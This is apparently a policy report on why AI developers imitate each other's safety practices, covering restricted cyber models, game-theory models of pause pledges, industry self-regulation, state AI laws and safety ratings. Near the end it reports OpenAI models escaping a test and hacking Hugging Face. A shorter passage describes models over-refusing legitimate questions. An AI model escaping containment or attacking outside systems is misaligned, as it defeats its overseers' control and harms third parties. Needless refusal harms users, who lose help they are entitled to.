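On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* put it at 11, perhaps because it counted only the main partners. The table shows what Anthropic's two closest rivals did next.

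| Developer | Date in 2026 | Days after Glasswing | Restricted model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 April | – | Claude Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations |
| OpenAI | 14 April | 7 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders, with plans for thousands |
| OpenAI | 7 May | 30 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind | 21 July | 105 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |

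OpenAI's access programme for security work was older than Anthropic's Glasswing, so the idea of giving vetted users special access can't have come from Glasswing. Machine Heart's *OpenAI Unveils Cyber‑Focused GPT‑5.4‑Cyber* reported that the programme had begun a little over two months before OpenAI's announcement. In March OpenAI had also released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for "high" hacking ability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Several outlets nevertheless treated OpenAI's announcement, which came seven days after Anthropic's, as a reply. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch* wrote that OpenAI was "applying a similar logic". Glasswing may have affected when OpenAI expanded its programme.

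The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI kept GPT-5.4 on sale and gave vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, with more powerful functions for those who passed stricter checks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) notes that OpenAI criticised Anthropic's approach when announcing its own. OpenAI's approach helps more defenders, including small teams that would never be included in a list of 40, but it depends much more on the quality of the vetting.

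OpenAI's next model came closer to Mythos Preview. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with it (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI again limited this version to vetted users.

Google's decision is more likely to reflect its rivals' example, because it came after both had acted and Google gave much the same reason. Google DeepMind (2026) said that restricted access would give "frontline defenders a head start". It did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google later expanded the arrangement into a programme for cloud customers, government agencies and security firms, which it announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. By then the safeguard was also a way to sell a product. According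 to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners must pass due-diligence checks, and some tasks useful to both attackers and defenders remain restricted.

Governments were involved almost from the start. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that by late April Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with US agencies to decide who would have access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, within days of its public launch. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that when OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, only people approved by the White House could use it at first. Similar restrictions on these two models are therefore poor evidence that the companies were copying each other.

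Withholding a whole model did not last long. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Glasswing. The company now builds Fable and Mythos from the same underlying model and adds classifiers to Fable, an arrangement closer to OpenAI's than to the original Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely on 3 September, although it had reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards instead of limiting access to a short list of users. The safeguards included training the model to resist attempts to get past its refusals and monitoring it automatically whenever it used software tools.

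Restricted release also protects the public only until a less careful developer catches up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking ability and weak safeguards, was available to download about five months after Glasswing began. Those months still helped defenders who had early access and could repair their software in time.

### Cost, secrecy and dependence on the model

The table compares what a rival needs in order to follow each kind of practice.

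| | Interpretability methods | Open testing tools | Safeguards on deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Specialist researchers, and new autoencoders for each model | Computing time for the test conversations | Computing power during use, and lost or delayed customers |
| What rivals can see | Papers, code and tools for open-weight models | The full tool | The general design |
| Dependence on the developer's own model | High | Low | Moderate |

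Interpretability techniques are hard to transfer even when a company publishes everything it knows about them. Google DeepMind warns that circuit tracing can require a very large amount of computation on bigger models, and suggests that researchers use about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000. A developer with a frontier model needs much more computing power for this work than a student working on Gemma.

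Safeguards cost money for as long as the product is on sale. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra comes "with significant compute cost". Companies have good reason to keep the details of their classifiers secret, since attackers could use them to find gaps. A competitor can copy the decision to screen for biological misuse but has to develop most of the screening itself. It can reuse the general design on new models but needs to retest the safeguards on each one.

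Petri is cheaper than either, and anyone can inspect it, but it reached OpenAI's system card only because a government institute ran it. OpenAI and Google matched Anthropic's expensive biological safeguards within 71 days. Cost and secrecy therefore don't seem to decide which practices rival developers adopt first.

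## Why firms copy some practices and not others

Sociologists and management researchers have spent decades studying why firms copy some of their rivals' practices and not others, and several of their explanations apply to AI developers.

### Motives for copying

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm copies another because it thinks the other knows more. In rivalry-based theories, a firm copies its competitors to keep level with them or to limit competition with them.

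A developer may copy a rival because it sees the rival's launch as evidence that a practice is useful. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, for example, other companies learned that this kind of training was worth paying for. But if one company copies the leader and a third copies both, the third may think that two companies have judged the practice useful when only the leader has.

A company that copies out of rivalry doesn't have to believe the idea is good. It may doubt that many people want a research agent and still build one, because the engineers' time costs less than losing customers to a rival that turns out to be right. If every company builds one and hardly anyone uses it, they all waste money but none falls behind. This motive is often missing for safety practices, because a developer that skips a test its rival runs doesn't usually lose customers and may launch a few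 weeks sooner.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become more alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient, partly because they need to look legitimate. Governments and powerful partners can pressure them. Professionals with similar training take the same standards from one employer to the next. Managers who aren't sure what to do copy organisations that seem successful.

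In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how an organisation can adopt the policy or department that outsiders expect, then go on working much as before. Adopting a practice only on paper can bring most of the approval at a fraction of the cost, as long as outsiders can't easily check. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm may fail to carry out a standard through naivety as well as deception.

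These motives should produce different patterns of adoption. Firms driven by rivalry should copy soon after a launch, as happened with research agents. Firms that want to look legitimate should tend to adopt practices around public deadlines, and several safety frameworks did appear around the summit in France in early 2025. Naver's garbled copy of Google DeepMind's testing rule also suggests that Naver wanted a framework more than it wanted that particular test.

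### A simple decision rule

A firm that weighs these motives as a business decision will adopt a practice if

R + P + L > C + D

where R is the added revenue, P is the value of a better reputation, L is the legal cost it avoids, C is the cost of the practice itself and D is the expected cost of delaying its products. The table applies the rule to Hazel, an invented developer. All the figures are made up, in millions of dollars a year.

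| | Product feature | System card | Pause commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added revenue (R) | 120 | 2 | 5 |
| Reputation (P) | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Avoided legal cost (L) | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Cost of the practice (C) | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected cost of delay (D) | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| Net gain | +90 | +6 | −60 |

Hazel would profit from the product feature unless revenue fell at least 75 per cent short of the forecast.

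Publishing a system card is also profitable for Hazel, but a small change could make it unprofitable. If the legal risk disappeared (L fell from 4 to 0) and reporters lost interest in missing cards (P fell from 6 to 3), Hazel would lose 1 million by publishing one. The missing cards of 2025 are consistent with a narrow margin like this, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all resumed publishing them after criticism.

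The pause commitment loses money because of the expected cost of delay. Hazel expects a 30 per cent chance each year that its safeguards won't be ready in time, and a pause would then cost it 300 million in lost sales, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 300 million = 90 million a year. Hazel could avoid that cost by wording the promise so vaguely that it would never have to pause. If the vague version brought benefits of 25 million instead of 40 million, and cost 2 million to write and administer, Hazel would gain 23 million, which is more than it would gain from a real promise or from no promise.

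The rule leaves out harm to people who neither buy from Hazel nor sue it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry instead of on individual firms. With AI, much of the cost could fall on the public. Even if a pause commitment prevented $1 billion of expected damage to other people, Hazel would lose $60 million a year by making it.

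Real companies can only guess at most of these numbers, and some guesses are much easier to correct than others. Hazel can measure the sales from a new feature within weeks, and so can its rivals if the feature is popular enough. But Hazel may never find out whether a pause prevented a disaster, so rivals learn less from watching a company pause than from watching it sell something.

### When the payoff depends on rivals

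Hazel would lose 60 million if it alone made the promise, because its customers could go elsewhere during a pause. Suppose it has one rival, Linden, with the same costs and benefits. If Linden also promised to pause at the same level of risk, most customers would have to wait, and each company's expected cost of delay might fall from 90 million to 10 million. Both would then gain 20 million a year.

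Whether Linden follows depends on how much it could earn by staying out. The table shows two possibilities, again with invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both promise | 20 each | 20 each |
| Only Hazel promises | Hazel −60, Linden 10 | Hazel −60, Linden 50 |
| Only Linden promises | Hazel 10, Linden −60 | Hazel 50, Linden −60 |
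| Neither promises | 0 each | 0 each |

In an assurance game, each company does best by making the same choice as the other. If Hazel promises first and Linden believes it will keep its word, Linden follows, because it earns 20 million by following and 10 million by staying out. Going first is still risky for Hazel, which loses 60 million if Linden doesn't follow and gains only 20 million if it does. It is worthwhile only if Hazel thinks Linden is more than 75 per cent likely to follow.

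In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by not promising, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both promised. Linden now earns 50 million by not promising when Hazel does, so setting an example only costs Hazel money. The two games differ only in how much one company profits from the other's restraint. In practice, that profit depends on how easily customers can switch and how long a pause is likely to last.

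A penalty can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. If a regulator fined any company 31 million for staying out, Linden would earn 19 million by staying out and 20 million by following. The fine would have to be more than 60 million to get both companies to promise without waiting for each other.

Facing the same choice with every new generation of models can also help developers keep a promise. Suppose each company keeps its promise as long as the other does, and gives it up for good once the other breaks it. Linden would get 50 million this year and nothing afterwards if it cheated, or 20 million every year if both companies kept the promise. Linden does better by keeping it if it values each year's money at 60 per cent or more of the previous year's. If Hazel took two years to notice the cheating, Linden would collect 50 million twice, and that threshold would rise to about 77 per cent.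 So companies will find it harder to keep a promise if they can't check on each other, or if they expect whoever is ahead next year to win the whole market.

The leader's job is harder when there are more companies. Suppose Hazel has four rivals, and each one that makes the promise cuts Hazel's expected cost of delay by 20 million. Hazel loses 60 million by promising if no rival has promised, 40 million if one has and 20 million if two have. It breaks even if three have and makes money only if all four have. A single example wouldn't persuade Hazel. It might persuade a company with less to lose, whose adoption might then persuade another, but the practice stops spreading once the next company needs more adopters than there are.

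Safety frameworks may have stalled in this way after March 2025, but there are other possible reasons, such as weaker public pressure on Chinese developers. Anthropic's "race to the top" works only if firms will adopt a practice once a few competitors have (an assurance game with a low threshold), or if each firm gains from adopting the practice on its own.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

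The American chemical industry tried to raise its standards without a regulator or penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The best-known cause was the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage the reputation of them all.

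In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but didn't say by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox report that it had not expelled any.

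To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox compared its members with other chemical firms. They drew data on 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

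Large and well-known firms were more likely to join the programme, and so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After it began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared how fast firms cut their total emissions before and after 1990. In their main firm-level estimate, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

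It is safer to conclude that membership brought no detectable improvement in emissions than that it made firms worse. The lack of a detectable improvement is still a poor result for a programme meant to reduce emissions. When King and Lenox allowed for all fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start and had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The study's models explain little of the variation between firms.

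The desire to look legitimate is a good explanation of why firms joined Responsible Care, and adoption only on paper may explain why so little changed. King and Lenox warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making clean and dirty firms look alike. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could probably have pointed to their own progress. King and Lenox also suggest that the program may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the firms outside it, which then had more reason to improve.

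Safety frameworks have similar weaknesses, since companies largely judge their own compliance. But AI companies didn't adopt them in the same order. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks and also received the two highest scores from Stelling and colleagues. This is some evidence that frameworks didn't begin as cover for poor performers, though later adopters may have had that motive.

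### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review each other's plants. Rees's *Hostages of each other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. The title refers to the operators' sense that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them.

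Much of the pressure comes from peers. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO holds a closed session every year where chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment in meetings, but INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a later article. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment to the commission, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

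Like the fine in the invented example, the threat of a shutdown makes staying out more expensive. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation reduced competition among utilities. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't usually lose its customers to another utility, so the delay cost it less than it would have in an open market.

Rees's evidence is good on how managers understood the change but weaker on what caused it. Every American operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO's part in the improvement is therefore hard to separate from the regulator's.

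Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster involving one company's model would probably turn the public against the others too. But AI developers compete for the same customers, many of whom can switch to a rival's model within days. Anthropic would lose far more business during a long pause than a utility did while it repaired a reactor.

### Takeover defences and shared directors

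How quickly firms copy a practice also depends on how they are connected. In the 1980s, American companies that feared hostile takeovers adopted two kinds of protection. A poison pill makes a takeover very expensive, typically by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder's stake passes a certain limit. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

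In a 1997 study of large American companies, Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve compared how poison pills and golden parachutes spread. Poison pills spread quickly through directors who sat on more than one board, while golden parachutes spread slowly, mainly between companies in the same area. Both practices were responses to the same wave of takeovers, so the threat alone can't explain the difference. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, cite the study for the point that practices can spread faster through a dense network of shared directors than through sparse local networks.

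A few directors who sit on many boards can make a network dense. Someone who sits on ten boards links 45 pairs of companies (10 × 9 ÷ 2), the same number as 45 people who each sit on two. In 1974, more than 90 people each sat on at least five major American boards. Chu and Davis cite a calculation that a flu virus spreading only through monthly board meetings could have gone from the J.P. Morgan Chase boardroom in January 2001 to 80 per cent of America's thousand largest companies by May.

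That network has since become sparser. Chu and Davis analysed more than 27,000 directors and almost 2,500 boards between 1997 and 2010, and found that companies had stopped preferring directors who sat on many other boards. By 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When they repeated an older test of how practices spread, links to several earlier adopters no longer explained which companies adopted next. The 1980s result is a poor guide to how boards influence each other today, but it still shows that two solutions to the same problem can spread at very different speeds.

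Firms can also copy a practice quickly when its merit is disputed. Poison pills spread fast even though critics objected that they could protect poor managers as well as good companies.

American competition law generally forbids direct competitors to share directors, so practices have to spread between leading AI developers in other ways. Researchers who change employers can easily pass on a testing method, as can outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which work with several developers. But an outside tester can only recommend that a company delay a launch, and can't vote to adopt a practice as a director can.

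### Visible benefits, delay and shared knowledge

The rule and the industry studies suggest three questions to ask about any AI practice. The table gives answers for six practices, and those in the middle columns are rough judgements.

| Practice | Can customers see the benefit? | Can it delay a release? | Do rivals know how to do it? | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Yes | Rarely | Yes | OpenAI and Google within about 135 days |
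| Reasoning models | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Five of nine companies within 165 days |
| System cards | Some business customers can | Slightly | Yes | Five of nine companies publish dangerous-capability results |
| Biological safeguards | Rarely | Sometimes | In outline | The three leading developers within 71 days |
| Human uplift trials | No | Yes | Partly | None of nine on current flagship models |
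| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | Yes | Eight of twelve frameworks |

Public knowledge of a practice seems to matter least in whether firms copy it. Any developer can read a rival's conditions for halting development, and many good governance practices are publicly known but unused. Developers copied reasoning models quickly even though OpenAI had published only the general method.

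The effects of visible benefits and delay are harder to separate. Both product features in the table have a benefit that customers can see, and both rarely delay a release, so either trait could explain why they spread. Six hand-picked examples are not enough to determine how much each trait matters.

Biological safeguards are the hardest case for the decision rule to explain, because few customers benefit from them. But the three developers' models reached similar thresholds at about the same time, and OpenAI and Google would have risked their reputations by ignoring their own frameworks. No company wants its chatbot to help someone make a biological weapon, either. Such an attack may be unlikely, but the legal and reputational damage to the company could be very large.

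Conditions for halting development seem surprisingly common given how expensive they could be, but publishing them costs a company little at first. Most of the expense comes only if a dangerous model arrives before its safeguards are ready. The number of companies that have published such conditions is therefore a weak measure of this practice, and it is better to look at whether companies keep them over time.

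Practices that take little effort are also more common in safety research than demanding ones. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten AI alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, which takes little more than a few paragraphs. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its central claim, which would take outside researchers and might show the claim to be wrong. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie treats adopting stricter research norms as a coordination problem in which whoever moves first is at a disadvantage.

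### Does safety sell?

If customers paid enough for safety, developers would copy it as readily as they copy research agents. Anthropic's claim that the market values trustworthy systems is most plausible for business customers. A bank that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to worry that hidden instructions could hijack the agent. It can ask for test results and compare suppliers before signing a contract. GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to hijacking is both useful to such a customer and good for safety.

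Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best historical example of a safety method that also made products more reliable. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to keep AI systems in line with what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. Other chatbot developers widely adopted it too, and they hardly needed a safety argument to do so because it made their products better.

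Many other practices protect people who aren't the customer. A company that uses Claude to write software gains nothing when Claude refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, and it loses time if the classifier that blocks such requests also blocks a legitimate question about biology. Caution can also make a product less useful in ordinary work. In 2025, OpenAI found that Claude models avoided errors partly by declining to answer. Customers may well pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay for a pause commitment.

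Customers also have to be able to tell a safe product from one whose maker only says it is safe. King and Lenox compare this problem to the market for used cars, where a buyer who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price for a good one. A business that uses an AI agent can measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but it can't easily find out how thoroughly the developer tested for a rare disaster. A developer that cuts those tests may therefore lose no sales.

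Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because its models are also among the most capable. Better evidence would come from customers who chose a safer model over a more capable one at the same price. Google's programme for vetted users of its hacking model shows that a company can sell a restricted product, but those customers are paying for the ability to find software flaws, not for the restrictions.

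Safety may also help a developer to hire. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI. A company that competes for a small number of researchers has reason to avoid such departures. But hiring can hinder the spread of safety practices. If the researchers who care most about safety gather at one company, its rivals have fewer employees to argue for the same practices.

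## Incidents, laws and public ratings as causes of adoption

Few customers pay for protections that mainly benefit strangers, but other people can pressure developers to adopt them. Governments can ask for promises or pass laws, families can sue, and journalists and nonprofits can publish embarrassing comparisons. In the decision rule for the invented company Hazel, this pressure raises the value of a good reputation (P) or of avoiding legal costs (L). The pressure also makes imitation harder to detect, because two developers that adopt the same practice may both be responding to it.

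### Promises and laws since 2023

The table covers five government measures. Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion individual calculations.

| Measure | Main demands | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Red-teaming, security for model weights, public reports on capabilities and risks, and five others | 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 | Voluntary, with no penalties |
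| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and withhold models with unacceptable risks | 20 companies that signed | Voluntary, and the deadline for frameworks passed in February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Safety framework, risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports and, with exceptions, outside evaluation | Companies that sign it | Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is law |
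| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Published framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | Developers above the training threshold, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Same thresholds as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

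*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and codes, including the last four in the table. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

None of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published a framework when the White House announced its commitments. Five had published one by June 2026, all before the EU's code came out, so the laws had not yet led any company to publish its first framework.

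The Seoul pledge probably led to some additional frameworks. Nine of the twelve published frameworks came out after it, many of them close to its deadline. Seven of the nine index companies signed it, and five of those seven have a framework. The other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, didn't sign and have none. Google DeepMind may well have wanted something to show at the summit, since it published its framework only four days before the opening, although the framework looks like voluntary imitation because it came before the pledge.

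Companies can also act before a law exists. While California's legislature was debating SB 1047 in 2024, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed that September, developers had reason to show they could regulate themselves. The White House commitments, however, came too late to explain the first system cards with safety tests, because OpenAI had published GPT-4's card four months earlier and Anthropic had published Claude 2's a few days earlier.

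### What the White House signatories did

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety tests or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published.

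The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.

Some of the high marks took the companies very little effort. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. The average score for marking AI-made audio and images so that people can trace them was 92 per cent, but half of the companies had no models that make audio or images and got full marks automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

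Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because none of the other five companies scored above 67 per cent, so the average can't be higher than 21 per cent. A zero may also reflect secrecy, since only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting and a company has good reason to hide how it guards its weights.

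The study measures how many promises the companies visibly kept. It does not show whether the promises changed their behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The scores suggest that the companies already closest to the commitments signed first. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better. King and Lenox found the reverse in the chemical industry, where firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join.

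### From company practice to law

Safety frameworks began as company policies, and lawmakers then made them compulsory. In SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature acknowledged that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

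California's law on frontier AI models took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

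Most importantly, the developer must comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore enforce promises that companies could once ignore. But the company still decides how much to promise, because it chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

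New York's law shows that legislators copy each other too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. In the compromise, California's wording replaced much of the original. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, lists the same ten topics as California's law and repeats its finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

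The amendment also brought New York's penalties closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for a company with over $500 million in revenue. In the invented example of Hazel and Linden, it took a fine of $31 million to make Linden follow Hazel's lead.

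Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law is stricter than the other two in that it requires outside evaluation. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York's removed one from the RAISE Act.

CSIS concludes that bills resembling existing industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. For example, an early version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing high-risk models, but the final version doesn't. The Seoul signatories had already promised to withhold such models, so at least some companies were willing to promise this only while nobody could enforce it.

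Laws based on current practice also suit companies that already follow it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, while several business groups opposed the bill or wanted changes. Anthropic had been publishing a framework for two years, so the law required little new work from it and could oblige its competitors to publish frameworks too.

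California's law has applied to few developers so far. As of May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the law's training threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Their developers, xAI and OpenAI, both had frameworks before the law passed. The true number of models may be higher, because outsiders have to estimate the training figures.

SB 53 matters more for xAI's system cards, because releasing a model without any safety results, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now be illegal in California. But xAI published the missing card before the governor signed the law, so the law can help explain why xAI continues to publish cards but not why it resumed.

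State laws may also affect how developers act elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would in practice make the three states' rules a national standard. Congress could still prevent this. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would impose similar duties but block state laws on AI development for three years.

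#### An incident below the threshold

In an early case for SB 53's incident rules, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report. Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident involve death, injury or at least a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it.

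California's attorney general opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The incident also seems to have changed OpenAI's position on SB 53, which it had opposed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A stronger law also had an advantage for OpenAI, because its competitors would have to follow the same rules.

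### Mistral's last place

Mistral, a French company, operates in a heavily regulated region and signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU's code, but still publishes very little about safety. In July 2026 it came last of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, scoring 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

The Seoul pledge committed Mistral to publishing a framework by February 2025, but Mistral still hadn't published one in June 2026. The pledge carried no penalty for missing the deadline. Mistral may have given a framework privately to the EU's AI Office, as the code allows.

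California's law may not apply to Mistral, since CSIS found three models above the state's threshold and none of them is Mistral's. The EU sets its threshold for the strictest duties ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and can also apply those duties to smaller models it considers dangerous.

Mistral got its grade partly because it didn't answer the index's survey, and some reviewers found "not much to evaluate". But it also did badly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help, and the Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders downplay or dismiss extreme risks. A missing framework is probably less dangerous at Mistral than at a company with more capable models, but it would become more dangerous if Mistral caught up.

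### How the AI Safety Index is made

The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their rules for whistleblowers.

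The seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in every area they were qualified to judge. They graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall score.

This method lets experts use their judgement when a simple checklist would mislead them, but it makes the results harder to check. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that all the experts gave middling grades or that they disagreed. Equal weighting also lets a company partly make up for poor safety tests by sharing more information.

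The table shows the overall grades in all four editions. A dash means that the edition didn't include the company.

| Developer | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
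| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The top three companies all have better grades than in 2024, but most of their improvement came in the first year, and no company has ever scored above a C+. Between the last two editions, only Meta improved and four companies did worse.

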